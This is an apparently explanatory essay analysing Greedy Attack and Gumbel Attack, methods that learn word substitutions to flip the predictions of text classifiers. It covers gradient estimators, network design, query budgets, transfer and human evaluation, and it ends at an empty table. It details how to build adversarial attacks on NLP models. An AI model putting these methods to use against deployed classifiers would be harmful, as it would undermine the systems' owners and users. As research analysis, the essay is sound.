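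In *SIMPLE*, Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues (2022) draw exactly k items instead of using a blend, and compute the gradient from each item's exact probability of being selected. There are 83 billion ways to choose 5 positions out of 400, but the computation takes only about 2,000 steps because it just tracks the probability of having picked j items among the first i. The method had lower bias and variance than the other estimators they tested, and it improved results on a version of the L2X task that used beer reviews.

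### Choosing the temperature

At a high temperature, the blend is nearly uniform and unlike any real word. The gradient varies little from one draw to the next, but Maddison and colleagues point out that it is unbiased only for the relaxed objective. It is biased for the original objective, which uses discrete words.

At a low temperature, the blend is close to a real word, but the gradient becomes erratic. The rate at which a word's weight rises with its own total is

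yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) / τ

For word 2 in the draw above, this gradient is 0.48 at τ = 0.5 and about 1.0 at τ = 0.1, but only 0.0000001 at τ = 0.01. If the two leading words had tied, it would have been 25 at τ = 0.01. At very low temperatures, most draws therefore give the attacker almost no gradient to learn from, and a few near-ties produce very large gradients.

*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) shows how bias can build up when a computation contains many random choices in sequence. At τ = 1, gradient estimates for a simulation stayed close together, but their average moved further from the true gradient as the simulation ran for more steps.

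Jang and colleagues recommend starting with a high temperature and lowering it gradually. On one task they used τ = max(0.5, exp(−rt)), where t is the number of training steps and r is 0.0001 or 0.00001. The temperature reaches its floor of 0.5 after about 7,000 or 69,000 steps, depending on r, so even the last stage of training uses noticeable blends. Maddison and colleagues kept the temperature fixed and did not find lowering it important. But *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports that lowering it too fast severely damaged performance.

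Maddison and colleagues also give a cautious upper limit on the temperature of 1/(n − 1) for a choice among n options. Below this limit, the distribution of relaxed draws never peaks at a blend of options, whatever the options' probabilities. For 500 candidate words the limit is about 0.002, and at that temperature nearly all gradients would vanish. Chen and colleagues used a fixed temperature of 0.1 for L2X, above the limit for any choice among more than 11 words.

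### When the blend fools the victim and no real word does

The relaxation gap is the loss of attack strength when one real word replaces a blend. Consider a victim model that reads a single number x from a word's embedding and calls the text positive if

L = 4|x| − 1

is above zero. A neural network can compute |x| with two ordinary hidden units, one that responds to positive values and one that responds to negative values. Suppose that the attacker has two candidates, A with x = 1 and B with x = −1. Both give L = 3, or a 95% probability of "positive". But an equal blend has x = 0 and L = −1, so the probability falls to 27% and the prediction changes.

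In this example the blend succeeds whenever A's weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. If the attacker gives A and B equal probabilities, the share of relaxed draws that land in this range depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Relaxed draws that fool the victim | Real words that fool the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 0% |

An attacker trained at a high temperature would appear to succeed almost every time. Lowering the temperature makes the training score more accurate, but it cannot make either word fool the target model.

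The underlying problem, according to Gourevitch and colleagues, is that the gradient also depends on the victim's outputs on blends of words, when only its outputs on real words matter to the attacker. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every real text and still give an attacker different gradients.

The choice of positions has a similar gap. During training, an attacker limited to two changes can mask four words halfway, because their values of Uᵢ add up to 2. If the victim's decision depends on all four words, masking them halfway may flip the label even when completely masking any two would not.

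Recent work on language models suggests the gap can be large. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) looked for a 20-token suffix that would make a model respond in German. When the optimiser could use any vectors in place of real tokens, it succeeded on 96.7% of 30 prompts with one model and 93.3% with another, while a search over real tokens did worse. A Gumbel-softmax attacker is limited to blends of existing tokens, so this comparison probably overstates the gap it would face.

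Making the attacker more confident narrows the gap in some cases. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) analyses a simpler relaxation with no random draw, in which the model receives the average of the word embeddings, weighted by the attacker's probabilities. If the model's output has limited curvature, the error is at most proportional to the variance of the embeddings around that average, so it approaches zero as one word's probability approaches 1.

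Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, studied networks in which training must select one logic gate, such as AND or OR, for each unit. Gerlach proved that even when the best relaxed network is almost certain about every gate, picking the likeliest gates can give a network that is worse than the best discrete one by a fixed amount. The proof uses networks with more and more units, so the result is probably less of a concern for an attack that changes two words than for one that changes hundreds.

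An attacker can check sampled texts before using them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of their samples fail even when training has succeeded, so they draw several and test each one on the victim model.

### Straight-through gradients

The straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax, which Jang and colleagues also proposed, instead shows the victim model only real words during training, so the attacker is not rewarded for impossible inputs. It rounds the blend to a single word in the forward pass, then uses the derivative of the blend in the backward pass as if no rounding had taken place. *Mind the Gap* (2025) used the same approach to train logic-gate networks and found consistently small differences between the training and final versions.

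The straight-through gradient can still be wrong. In the two-word example, the victim's slope at word A is 4, and moving to word B changes x by −2. The gradient predicts that switching to B will lower L by 8, but the switch leaves L unchanged. At B, it predicts the same drop from switching back to A. HotFlip's estimate of a word swap's effect can fail in the same way because it also uses the slope at the current word.

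ReinMax, an estimator from 2023, averages the slopes at both words. In the example, these are 4 and −4, so it correctly predicts no change. However, its estimates vary more from draw to draw. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax, compared with 2.7 for an older straight-through estimator without Gumbel noise. They then developed two versions of ReinMax with less variance. In a model of handwritten digits with eight 64-way choices, the test loss was 106.0 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax, 103.4 for ReinMax and 102.8 for the better of the two new versions.

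Gourevitch and colleagues found that the ranking of gradient estimators depends on the task. They developed REDGE, which turns random noise into a choice through a series of denoising steps. A weak model that solved 1% of Sudoku puzzles on its own solved 89% when guided by REDGE, compared with about 85% when guided by the best existing estimators. When they optimised the puzzles directly, without that model, the best methods solved more than 90%, and both REDGE and Gumbel-softmax did worse. None of these tests involved attacks on text classifiers, so it is unclear how much a learned attacker would gain from a newer estimator.

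### Learning without the victim's gradient

All of these methods need the gradient of the victim model. The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, needs only its outputs. It rests on the identity

∇F = E[f(j) · ∇ log pⱼ]

where E is the average over random draws of j. The attacker draws a real word, queries the victim and makes that word more likely in proportion to its score. There is no blend and no relaxation gap, and the gradient is correct on average.

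The score-function estimator's weakness is high variance, because each query to the victim tests only the word drawn, whereas Gumbel-softmax gets information about every candidate from one backward pass. If only 1 of 500 equally likely candidates flips the prediction, and the score is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, then on average 499 of every 500 draws produce no update. A graded score helps, and so does subtracting a baseline such as the average score, which reduces the variance without changing the average gradient.

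The evidence on whether the relaxation works better than the score function is mixed. On a digit model with twenty 10-way choices, Jang and colleagues reported a test loss of 101.5 for Gumbel-softmax, 107.8 for its straight-through version and 110.6 for the score function. They rounded the blends for testing, so the advantage held despite the relaxation gap. Maddison and colleagues compared their relaxation with stronger score-function methods and found that it generally did better when the model's layers were nonlinear and worse when they were linear.

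Yang and colleagues chose the relaxation for Gumbel Attack and report that it gave better performance with lower variance. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) found similar results with Gumbel-softmax, REINFORCE and REBAR on the related task of selecting the features that explain a prediction. REBAR is a hybrid that uses the relaxation to reduce REINFORCE's variance. *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling* (2024) returns to the score function for choosing k items because relaxing the subsets gives biased gradients, as Gumbel-softmax does.

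## The identifier and perturber networks

Gumbel Attack replaces the two stages of greedy search with two neural networks. The identifier outputs a probability for each position in the text, and the perturber outputs a probability for each word in a fixed dictionary at each position. The attacker trains both against one victim model. Altering a new text then takes one pass through each network and no queries to the victim.

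### The shared architecture

Yang and colleagues use one design for both networks and for all three of their victim models. Chen and colleagues use it too, for the part of L2X that picks out the words explaining a verdict on a film review. Its main component is the convolutional filter, which slides along the text and computes one number from each group of three neighbouring words. For a review padded or cut to 400 words, the steps are:

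| Step | What it does | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Turns each word into a vector | 400 vectors |
| Common layer | 100 filters | 100 numbers per position |
| Local branch | Two layers of 50 filters | 50 numbers per position |
| Global branch | Keeps each common filter's highest value, then applies a dense layer | 100 numbers for the whole review |
| Merging | Attaches the global numbers to every position, then applies 50 filters | 50 numbers per position |
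| Output layer | Treats each position separately | 1 number per position (identifier) or 500 (perturber) |

The local branch supplies the context of a word, such as a "not" just before "good". Each layer of filters reads three neighbouring positions, so the output for a position depends directly on the word itself and the four words on each side. Words further away can affect it only through the global branch. That branch keeps only the highest value of each filter, so it can detect that a word like "superb" occurs somewhere in the review, but not where or how often.

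The two networks differ only in their output layer, which has 51 parameters in the identifier and 25,500 in the perturber. The identifier applies one softmax across the text, so its 400 probabilities add up to 1. The perturber applies a separate softmax at each position, producing 200,000 probabilities per review. If the attacker changes two words, it uses only 1,000 of these.

The perturber's dictionary contains the 500 most frequent words. For a news classifier that reads single characters, Yang and colleagues use the alphabet instead, and each position is a character.

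### The identifier's objective

The attacker trains the identifier to maximise

(1/|D|) · Σ log f(U(α, x, ε) ⊙ x), summed over all texts x in D

where

- D is the set of training texts and |D| is their number;
- α stands for all the identifier's weights, which training adjusts;
- ε is the random Gumbel noise;
- U is the relaxed mask, which gives each position a value between 0 (untouched) and 1 (fully masked), taken as the largest value from k relaxed draws;
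- ⊙ means applying the mask, by blending each word's embedding with that of the padding word;
- f is the score of the attack on the resulting text.

Yang and colleagues define f as the probability that the altered text changes the victim's prediction. If f were 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a successful one, its logarithm would be infinite for every failure. Training therefore needs the graded score that greedy search also uses, 1 − p, where p is the victim's probability for the original class.

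The logarithm helps with texts that the victim classifies confidently. In a two-class model, the slope of f with respect to the gap between the two class scores has magnitude p(1 − p), while the slope of log f has magnitude p. At p = 0.99 these are 0.0099 and 0.99, so the logarithm makes the training signal 100 times as strong. But it also makes the objective a less direct measure of the success rate. Raising f from 0.001 to 0.01 on one text counts as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1 on another, although only the second change flips a prediction.

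Unlike Greedy Attack, the identifier trains on several masks at once. This helps with reviews like the earlier one, where masking either "great" or "superb" left the score at 0.05 but masking both raised it to 0.90. An identifier that gives each word a probability of 0.5 will pick both in half of all pairs of exact draws, for an average score of 0.475, so training favours choosing the two words together. The attacker cannot experiment on the review it is attacking, so D must contain enough similar texts for the network to learn the pattern.

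L2X also looks for influential words, but it keeps the k chosen words and masks the rest. Keeping "great" alone would explain the positive label, while an attack has to remove both "great" and "superb".

### The perturber's objective

Once the identifier is trained, the attacker fixes its weights and trains the perturber to maximise

(1/|D|) · Σ log f(V(θ, x, ε) ⊙_φ x), summed over all texts x in D

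Here θ stands for the perturber's weights and φ for the k positions that the identifier ranks highest in x. V contains a list of 500 relaxed weights for each position. The operation ⊙_φ puts a blend of dictionary words, weighted by V, at each position in φ and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

The perturber trains on the exact positions it receives during an attack, so only the choice of words has a relaxation gap at this stage. However, selecting the top k positions has no useful derivative, so no gradient from this stage reaches the identifier, and it cannot learn that one of its positions is hard to fill.

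Yang and colleagues fix the temperature at τ = 0.5 for both networks. At the start of training, when the 500 words are about equally likely, the largest weight in a blend averages about 0.63, so more than a third of the vector that the victim receives comes from other words. The blends get closer to real words as the perturber assigns more probability to a single word.

### Training and attack

Each training step starts with a small batch of texts and fresh noise. The attacker's network produces its probabilities, the relaxation turns them into a mask or a blend, and the victim model scores the result. The gradient then passes back through the victim and the blended embeddings to the attacker's network. The RMSprop optimiser updates only that network's weights, with a step size of 0.001.

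The training texts need no labels, because the attack tries to change the victim's prediction whether or not it is correct. An attacker can therefore train on any collection of similar texts. In the 2018 preprint, Yang and colleagues train for two epochs, or passes through the data. With one set of noise per text and epoch, training each network on the 25,000 IMDB training reviews takes 50,000 forward and backward passes through the victim. Training each on the 1.4 million texts of Yahoo! Answers takes 2.8 million.

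The attack itself uses neither noise nor temperature:

1. Run the text through the identifier and take the k positions with the highest probabilities.
2. Run the text through the perturber.
3. At each of the k positions, put in the dictionary word with the highest probability.

### One review from input to output

In this example, the victim classifies the review "a dull plot and wooden acting" as negative with probability 0.96, and k = 2. The identifier's probabilities are invented, and the relaxed draws are computed from them using the Gumbel-softmax formula at τ = 0.5, with one choice of noise.

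| | a | dull | plot | and | wooden | acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier's probability | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| One relaxed draw | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Another relaxed draw | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Mask U (the larger value) | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

In this training step, the victim receives a review in which "dull" is 85% padding and "wooden" 82%. Suppose its probability of "negative" falls to 0.45, so the score f is 0.55 and log f is −0.60. If both draws had selected "dull", "wooden" would have stayed almost intact, and the probability might have fallen only to 0.80, for a log f of −1.61. Over many such steps, the gradient raises the selection probabilities of positions that raise f when padded together.

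At attack time, the identifier picks "dull" and "wooden". The perturber has these probabilities, also invented, for the two positions:

| Dictionary word | In place of "dull" | In place of "wooden" |
|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| fun | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| must | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| waste | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The other 496 words together | 0.28 | 0.36 |

"Excellent" ranks first at both positions, so the output is "a excellent plot and excellent acting". The victim model will almost certainly classify this as positive, and so would any reader. The attack has changed the prediction without producing an adversarial example. Training would still reward it, because neither objective penalizes changing the meaning.

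### The 2018 and 2020 versions

The 2018 preprint has a longer objective. It multiplies the Gumbel term by a weight λ₁ and adds a term, with weight λ₂, that trains the networks to imitate the scores of Greedy Attack. For the perturber, the added term is

(λ₂/|D₀|) · Σ Σ log Σⱼ q_ij · f(x with word j at position i)

The outer sums run over the texts x in a small subset D₀ of the training data and over the k chosen positions i of each text. The inner sum runs over the dictionary, and q_ij is the perturber's probability for word j at position i. The attacker queries the victim once for every candidate at every chosen position. Yang and colleagues leave the other chosen positions masked while they score each candidate. The term grows as the perturber shifts probability towards words with high scores.

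The identifier has a matching term, based on the effect of masking each position in turn. The preprint gives its score as 1 − f, which would favour the positions whose masking does the least damage. This is probably a slip, since the preprint's algorithm picks the positions with the highest f, and the corresponding equation in the 2020 version has the opposite sign. It cannot have affected the reported results, because Yang and colleagues set λ₂ to zero whenever they trained an identifier.

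They used the imitation term only for the perturber on IMDB, where the Gumbel objective alone had too much variance given the limited training data. They first trained the perturber to imitate greedy scores on 1,000 reviews and then switched to the Gumbel objective, so the two terms were never combined as they are in the formula. Imitation would help because it gives the perturber a separate score for each of 500 real words at every chosen position, while two epochs of the Gumbel objective give it only two noisy blends per review. But with k = 2, scoring the 1,000 reviews takes a million queries, 20 times the number of passes in the two epochs of Gumbel training.

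In the 2020 version, the formulas contain only the Gumbel term. The text still describes a combination with Greedy Attack's approximation "on a small subset of the training data", but Yang and colleagues no longer mention the 1,000 reviews, so it is unclear whether the later IMDB results depended on them. In 2018 every method used the same 500 candidate words, but in 2020 Greedy Attack was limited to words with similar embeddings, while Gumbel Attack kept the 500.

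The versions also differ on whether Gumbel Attack is a black-box method. The preprint's table of methods has "Yes / No" for this. Its text explains that the Gumbel term needs the victim's gradients, but setting λ₁ to zero leaves only the imitation term, which needs just the victim's scores. The table in the 2020 version has "Yes", although the objective now consists entirely of the term that needs gradients, and the text assumes a differentiable victim. "Yes" is correct for the attack stage, or for the 2018 objective, but not for training with the 2020 objective.

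| Training objective | Access needed for training | Access needed for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel term only (2020, and most of the 2018 experiments) | Gradients, and a way to feed in blended embeddings | None |
| Imitation, then Gumbel (2018, perturber on IMDB) | The same, plus confidence scores for real texts | None |
| Imitation term only (proposed in 2018) | Confidence scores for real texts | None |

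Only the variant in the last row could be used against a service that accepts only typed text. Training both networks this way takes as many queries per training text as running Greedy Attack on it, or 1,400 for a 400-word review with k = 2. An attacker who trained on 1,000 reviews would make 1.4 million queries in advance and none afterwards. The experiments in both versions used the victim's gradients, so they did not measure this variant's success rate.

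The black-box variant would also lose the advantage of masking several words at once, because its training scores come from changing one position at a time. The identifier's imitation term is highest when all the probability is on the single best position, so it doesn't train the network to rank the second-best position correctly, which an attack with k = 2 needs.

L2X avoids needing the victim's gradients in another way. Chen and colleagues train a second network to predict the victim's output from the selected words, and they pass the gradient through that network instead of the victim. They need only the victim's class probabilities for ordinary, unmasked texts. An attacker could likewise train a substitute for the victim and run Gumbel training against it, but the attack's success would then depend on how well it transferred to the victim.

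### Draws that coincide

The k draws that form the mask U can select the same position more than once, so training often covers fewer positions than the attack changes. The 2018 framework describes a mask with exactly k ones, and the 2020 version corrects this to "at most k".

With the probabilities in the example, two exact draws would pick the same position 35% of the time, and more often as the identifier becomes more certain. If one position has a probability of 0.9, at least 81% of pairs match, and the network trains almost as if k were 1. This is most likely when masking one word is enough to flip the prediction. The second-ranked position then has little influence on training, but the attack still changes the word there.

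*Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* removes most of the overlap by making the draws depend on each other. It adds Gumbel noise to the scores once and then applies a softmax k times. After each round, every position's score changes by

log(1 − w)

where w is the weight that the position has just received. A position with w = 0.85 loses 1.9 points, which at τ = 0.5 cuts its odds in the next round by a factor of 44. The weights from all rounds add up to k, so the mask always covers the equivalent of k words. Either this method or SIMPLE, from Ahmed and colleagues, could replace the maximum over draws in Gumbel Attack without other changes to the identifier.

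### A fixed number of changes

The attacker has to choose k before training, because k sets the number of draws. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation, and because of it they left Gumbel Attack out of one of their tests with human readers, in which the other methods changed more and more words until the prediction flipped. Getting the best attack for every k from 1 to 5 would require training five identifiers and five perturbers. A network trained with k = 2 can be run with k = 5, but its lower-ranked choices would be positions that training rarely tested together.

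A fixed k also leads to unnecessary changes. Some reviews need only one substitution and others need ten, but the attack gets no feedback from the victim, so it changes k words in every text. An attacker with some access could substitute the words one at a time and check the prediction after each, using at most k queries per text. This would avoid unnecessary changes but would not help with texts that need more than k. Yang and colleagues suggest letting the perturber learn a distribution over the number of changes, and also suggest combining Gumbel Attack with Greedy Attack.

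### Masking as a guide to substitution

Like Greedy Attack, the identifier ranks words by the effect of masking them, so it can miss a word that would be better to replace. A high-ranking word may be in a position where none of the 500 dictionary words does much damage. The identifier is fixed before the perturber starts training, so its ranking can't be corrected.

Padding in the middle of a sentence is also unlike anything in the victim's training data, where padding fills out short texts. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, criticise explanation methods that remove words to see how a model's confidence changes, because part of the change may come from the strangeness of the input. They compared five ways of removing features and found that some produce stranger inputs than others. The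 problem is worse for an identifier, because it trains on vectors that mix words with padding, and no victim has been trained on such vectors. The victim's output on them might lead the identifier to favour positions that are sensitive to padding and not to real words.

*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) ranks words by the outcome of real substitutions instead. At first the attack has no queries to learn from, so it uses TextFooler's ranking by deletion. It then fits a logistic regression that predicts from a query's words whether the query will succeed, and ranks words by the coefficients. A learned attacker could do something similar by training the perturber first, on random positions, and then training the identifier on texts containing the perturber's substitutes. The identifier's masks would then blend each original word with its likely substitute,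 so padding would not be needed.

### Words chosen separately

The perturber's choice of word at one position doesn't depend on the words it draws for the others. Suppose a prediction flips if one position gets word A and the other gets word B, in either order, but not if both get the same word. A perturber that gives A and B equal probabilities at both positions succeeds in only half of its exact draws. Because it trains on both blends together, it could learn to always put A in the earlier position and B in the later one. But it would have to learn such a rule for every kind of text, and its output for a position depends mostly on the nearest words. Greedy Attack can avoid the problem by keeping its first substitute in place while it tries candidates for the next position.

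The perturber's word choices vary little in the 15 examples that Yang and colleagues print for Yahoo! Answers, where the victim sorts questions into ten topics. In each example, the perturber put the same word in both positions. It used "bush" in seven examples, always changing the predicted topic to politics and government, and "cup" in four, always changing it to sports. "Jesus" changed the topic to society and culture in two examples, one of which turned a question about how to learn Java into one about how to "learn jesus". "Windows" changed the topic to computers and "song" changed it to entertainment, in one example each.

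These are successful attacks chosen for display, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that the perturber mainly learned one trigger word for each of several topics. Repeating a trigger may be the best use of two changes against this victim, in which case choosing the words separately does not weaken the attack. But a network that has learned only a few triggers adapts very little to each text, and an attacker could get much of the same effect from a short list of trigger words.

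### One dictionary for every word

The same 500 words are available at every position, and a substitute need not be related to the word it replaces. Frequent words are a practical choice because they appear often in the victim model's training data and include strong signals such as "excellent" and "waste", but they rarely include a synonym for the word being replaced. Yang and colleagues print eight successful attacks on film reviews in the 2020 version, and none uses a synonym. "Disappointed" became "excellent" in two of them, "horrible" became "must", and "not impressed" became "amazing impressed". In another, the name of the actor Charles King became "waste King".

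An attacker could add a synonym rule by setting the probability of every unsuitable word to zero before the softmax. With a dictionary of only 500 words, many positions would then have no candidates. A dictionary of 10,000 words would offer more synonyms but enlarge the perturber's output layer from 25,500 parameters to 510,000. Most of those words would be rare in the training texts, so the perturber would have few chances to learn where each one works. Greedy Attack can use a different candidate set for each text, whereas a trained perturber can use only the words in its output layer.

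## Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack measured against each other

Yang and colleagues ran both attacks on three text classifiers, first for the 2018 preprint and then for the 2020 journal version. Greedy Attack had the highest success rate on all three, and Gumbel Attack took the least time per text. Most of the results appear only in charts, so the size of the gap is clear in only a few cases.

### The three victims and the five rivals

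| | IMDB | Yahoo! Answers | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Positive or negative film review | Ten question topics | Four news topics |
| Victim model | Word CNN | Word LSTM | Character CNN |
| Parameters | 351,002 | 7,146,166 | 11,337,988 |
| Training texts | 25,000 | 1,400,000 | 120,000 |
| Test texts | 25,000 | 60,000 | 7,600 |
| Average length | 325.6 words | 108.4 words | 278.6 characters |
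| Accuracy without an attack | 90.1% | 70.84% | 90.09% |

The published table gives the length of the AG's News items as 278.6 words, but the examples in the appendix have only about 40 words each, so the figure is presumably the number of characters.

The word-level CNN is the simplest of the victim models, with one layer of 250 filters, max-pooling and one hidden layer. The LSTM processes each question in both directions. The character-level CNN has six convolutional layers and an alphabet of 69 symbols. All three were standard designs at the time, and none was a pretrained transformer such as BERT.

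Yang and colleagues compared their attacks with five others:

- Delete-1 Score masks each word in turn, much as Greedy Attack does, and then leaves the k highest-scoring words masked.
- Saliency ranks words by the size of the victim's gradient and masks the top k.
- Projected FGSM picks k positions at random and replaces each word with the dictionary word that best fits the signs of the gradient, as in the attack of Papernot and colleagues.
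- Saliency-FGSM takes its positions from Saliency and its substitutes from Projected FGSM.
- DeepWordBug ranks words by a weighted sum of two scores, one based on the words before and one on the words after.

The accuracy figures under attack measure agreement, which is the share of test texts that the victim labels the same way before and after they are altered. Agreement is 100% before the attack, and the success rate is 100% minus agreement. Because the true labels are not used, the figures include texts that the victim had already misclassified, which make up 29% of the Yahoo! test set, and a changed prediction counts as a success even if the new label is correct.

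### Success rates

The clearest comparison is in the preprint, where Yang and colleagues report that changing two words in IMDB reviews lowered accuracy by 75% under Greedy Attack and by 25% under Gumbel Attack. Both attacks chose from the same 500 words.

The gap would remain even without the 9.9% of reviews that the CNN had already misclassified. If both attacks flipped all of those reviews, their success rates on the rest would be 72% and 17%. If they flipped none, the rates would be 83% and 28%.

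Greedy Attack tests 1,000 substitutions on a review before choosing two, whereas Gumbel Attack gets no feedback on the review it is changing. Lei and colleagues proved a guarantee for greedy search, but it does not apply here because their theorem does not cover this victim's hidden layer. The 75% is therefore an empirical result for this one classifier.

Most of Greedy Attack's strength seems to come from its second stage. Delete-1 Score ranks the words in almost the same way but only masks them. In one IMDB test by Yang and colleagues, Delete-1 Score had to change an average of 18.16 words to flip the prediction, compared with 2.12 for Greedy Attack.

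On Yahoo! Answers, Gumbel Attack had a lower success rate than Saliency-FGSM, which needs no training, only a gradient for each text. A shortage of data can hardly be the reason, since Gumbel Attack had 56 times as many training texts as on IMDB. Saliency-FGSM has the advantage of using the victim's gradient on the question it is altering, while the perturber has to rely on what worked for other questions. In the printed examples, the perturber used only five different words.

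The identifier may have been the better of the two networks here. The printed examples include five questions that both attacks changed. In each, Greedy Attack replaced one word, and Gumbel Attack replaced that word and one other. In a question about patents, for example, Greedy Attack changed "patent attorney" to "christians attorney", while Gumbel Attack changed it to "bush attorney" and also changed "good luck" to "good bush". In two of the five, both attacks replaced the shared word with the same substitute, so Gumbel Attack's second change was unnecessary. But Yang and colleagues picked these examples from successful attacks, so they don't show how often the identifier chose badly.

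On AG's News, Gumbel Attack came third, behind Greedy Attack and Delete-1 Score. It lowered accuracy by 46% when it changed ten characters. Greedy Attack caused a much larger drop by changing only five, which reduced accuracy to about 25%, the level of random guessing among four equally common topics.

Delete-1 Score makes no substitutions, so it probably beat Gumbel Attack by finding better positions. Gumbel Attack's identifier may have found worse ones because its score for a position depends directly on that position and the four on each side. Those nine positions cover a phrase in a film review, but little more than one word in a news item that the victim model processes character by character. Information about the rest of the item reaches the identifier only through its global branch.

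### Time and the break-even point

Yang and colleagues timed all the attacks on one Nvidia Tesla K80, a graphics processor from 2014, and spread Gumbel Attack's training time evenly over the test texts. They show the times only on a logarithmic chart, but write that Gumbel Attack was the most efficient method even with training included.

Their summary table also rates each attack's efficiency as high or low, using a limit of one second per text. The paper's introduction has the rule backwards, calling a method efficient if it takes longer than a second. If they meant less than a second, then Greedy Attack, Delete-1 Score and DeepWordBug each took more than a second per text on at least one data set, and Gumbel Attack, Saliency and Projected FGSM never did.

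If, as claimed, Gumbel Attack was faster than Greedy Attack over a whole test set with training included, it must have made up for its training time before the end of that set. The break-even point is therefore below 25,000 texts on IMDB, 60,000 on Yahoo! Answers and 7,600 on AG's News.

Counting passes through the victim model gives a rough estimate of the break-even points. The table below uses the preprint's settings, with two epochs of training for each network and 500 candidate words. The figures are for two changed words, or ten changed characters on AG's News, and a forward and backward pass together count as three queries. The IMDB figure includes the million queries used to train the perturber to imitate greedy scores.

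| | IMDB | Yahoo! Answers | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Attack, queries per text | 1,400 | 1,108 | 969 |
| Gumbel Attack's training, in queries | 1.3 million | 16.8 million | 1.44 million |
| Break-even number of texts | 930 | 15,200 | 1,490 |

These estimates leave out the computation inside the attacker's networks, so the true break-even points are higher. They also cover only one value of k. The charts show results for one to five words and one to ten characters, and training a separate attacker for each would multiply the computation needed for training.

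Allowing for failed attacks changes the picture more. On IMDB, Gumbel Attack succeeded a third as often as Greedy Attack, so its training pays off per successful example only after

1,300,000 / (1,400 / 3) ≈ 2,800 reviews

That is still a small part of the test set. Someone who needs tens of thousands of altered reviews, and does not mind which ones, would save a lot of computation by using Gumbel Attack.

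The query counts do not support the claim that Gumbel Attack also needs less computation than the gradient methods. Saliency needs one forward and one backward pass per text, equivalent to three queries. Gumbel Attack's training alone comes to 52 queries per test text on IMDB, 189 on AG's News and 280 on Yahoo! Answers. Batching probably explains why the measured running times give a different result. A graphics processor handles a batch of texts in little more time than a single text, and attackers train networks in batches. If Yang and colleagues ran the gradient methods on one text at a time, their chart would overstate the time those methods need.

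Greedy Attack may also have needed fewer queries in the 2020 version, which tried only words with embeddings close to the original word's. There may have been far fewer than 500 of these. On Yahoo! Answers, with two changes and fewer than 86 candidates per position, Greedy Attack would take fewer than 280 queries. Training Gumbel Attack would then use more queries than it saved, even over all 60,000 test questions.

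### Transfer to other models

For the transfer tests, Yang and colleagues trained two new victim models on each of the word-level data sets. For IMDB, they trained a CNN with more dense layers and an LSTM with the design used for Yahoo! Answers. For Yahoo! Answers, they trained a one-directional LSTM with pretrained GloVe embeddings and a CNN with the IMDB design. They then altered each test text to attack the original model and ran the altered text through the new models.

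Both attacks succeeded about as often on the new Yahoo! models as on the original. On IMDB, Greedy Attack's success rate fell and Gumbel Attack's stayed about the same, even when the new victim was an LSTM instead of a CNN. Jin and colleagues found a similar weakness in TextFooler, another greedy search. Long film reviews that fooled their CNN had almost no effect on BERT.

Greedy Attack may still be the better choice against an unknown model. With two words changed on IMDB, its success rate against the original model was 75%, compared with 25% for Gumbel Attack. Even if Gumbel Attack lost nothing on a new model, Greedy Attack would succeed more often as long as it kept more than a third of its successes. The text gives no figures for the new models, so it supports only the claim that Gumbel Attack loses less.

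There is a statistical reason to expect this. Suppose a substitute's effect on a classifier is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for every classifier trained on the task, and a quirk of the particular classifier. Suppose also that both parts are normally distributed across words with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 500 substitutes will then have a total effect of about 4.3 on the original victim, and on average half of that will come from the quirk. Only the shared half, about 2.15, will carry over to a new victim. An attacker who could pick words by their shared effect alone would get about 3.0 on both victims, which is worse than greedy search on the original and better on the new one.

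Gumbel Attack lies somewhere between these cases. It also trains against a single victim, so it can learn that victim's quirks, but only the ones that recur across many texts. The printed Yahoo! examples fit this account. Greedy Attack used 11 different substitutes in 14 examples that changed one word each, while Gumbel Attack used 5 in 15 examples that changed two words each, including "cup", which almost any topic classifier would associate with sport.

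The account also explains why Greedy Attack transferred well on Yahoo! Answers, where many of its substitutes were topic words such as "bible", "software" and "cup". Some of its IMDB substitutions in 2020 were much milder, such as "a bit weak" to "a really weak" and "life" to "lives", and there is little reason to expect the latter to affect a second classifier. However, the preprint reports the same pattern of transfer even though Greedy Attack used blunt substitutes there, such as "worst" for "subtle", so the choice of candidates can't be the whole explanation.

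The two attacks also succeeded on different reviews. An attack that flips only 25% of reviews probably flips the ones on which the victim was least certain, and other classifiers may be uncertain about many of the same reviews. Gumbel Attack's successes would then transfer well because those reviews were easy to flip, whatever words it used. Comparing the attacks only on reviews that both had flipped would separate the effect of easy reviews from the effect of word choice. Yang and colleagues assembled such a set for human readers in 2018 but do not report transfer results for it.

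They also don't specify what they compared the new models' predictions with. If they used the original victim's predictions, some of the apparent successes would be ordinary disagreement between classifiers. Two film-review classifiers that are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, disagree on 18% of reviews before anyone alters a word. Gumbel Attack's 25% is not far above that level, though Greedy Attack's 75% is. The problem doesn't arise if they compared each new model's prediction with its own prediction on the original text.

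### Human readers

Yang and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label original and altered texts. These are the 2020 results, with human accuracy measured against the true label:

| Attack | Changes per text | Original texts | Altered texts | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
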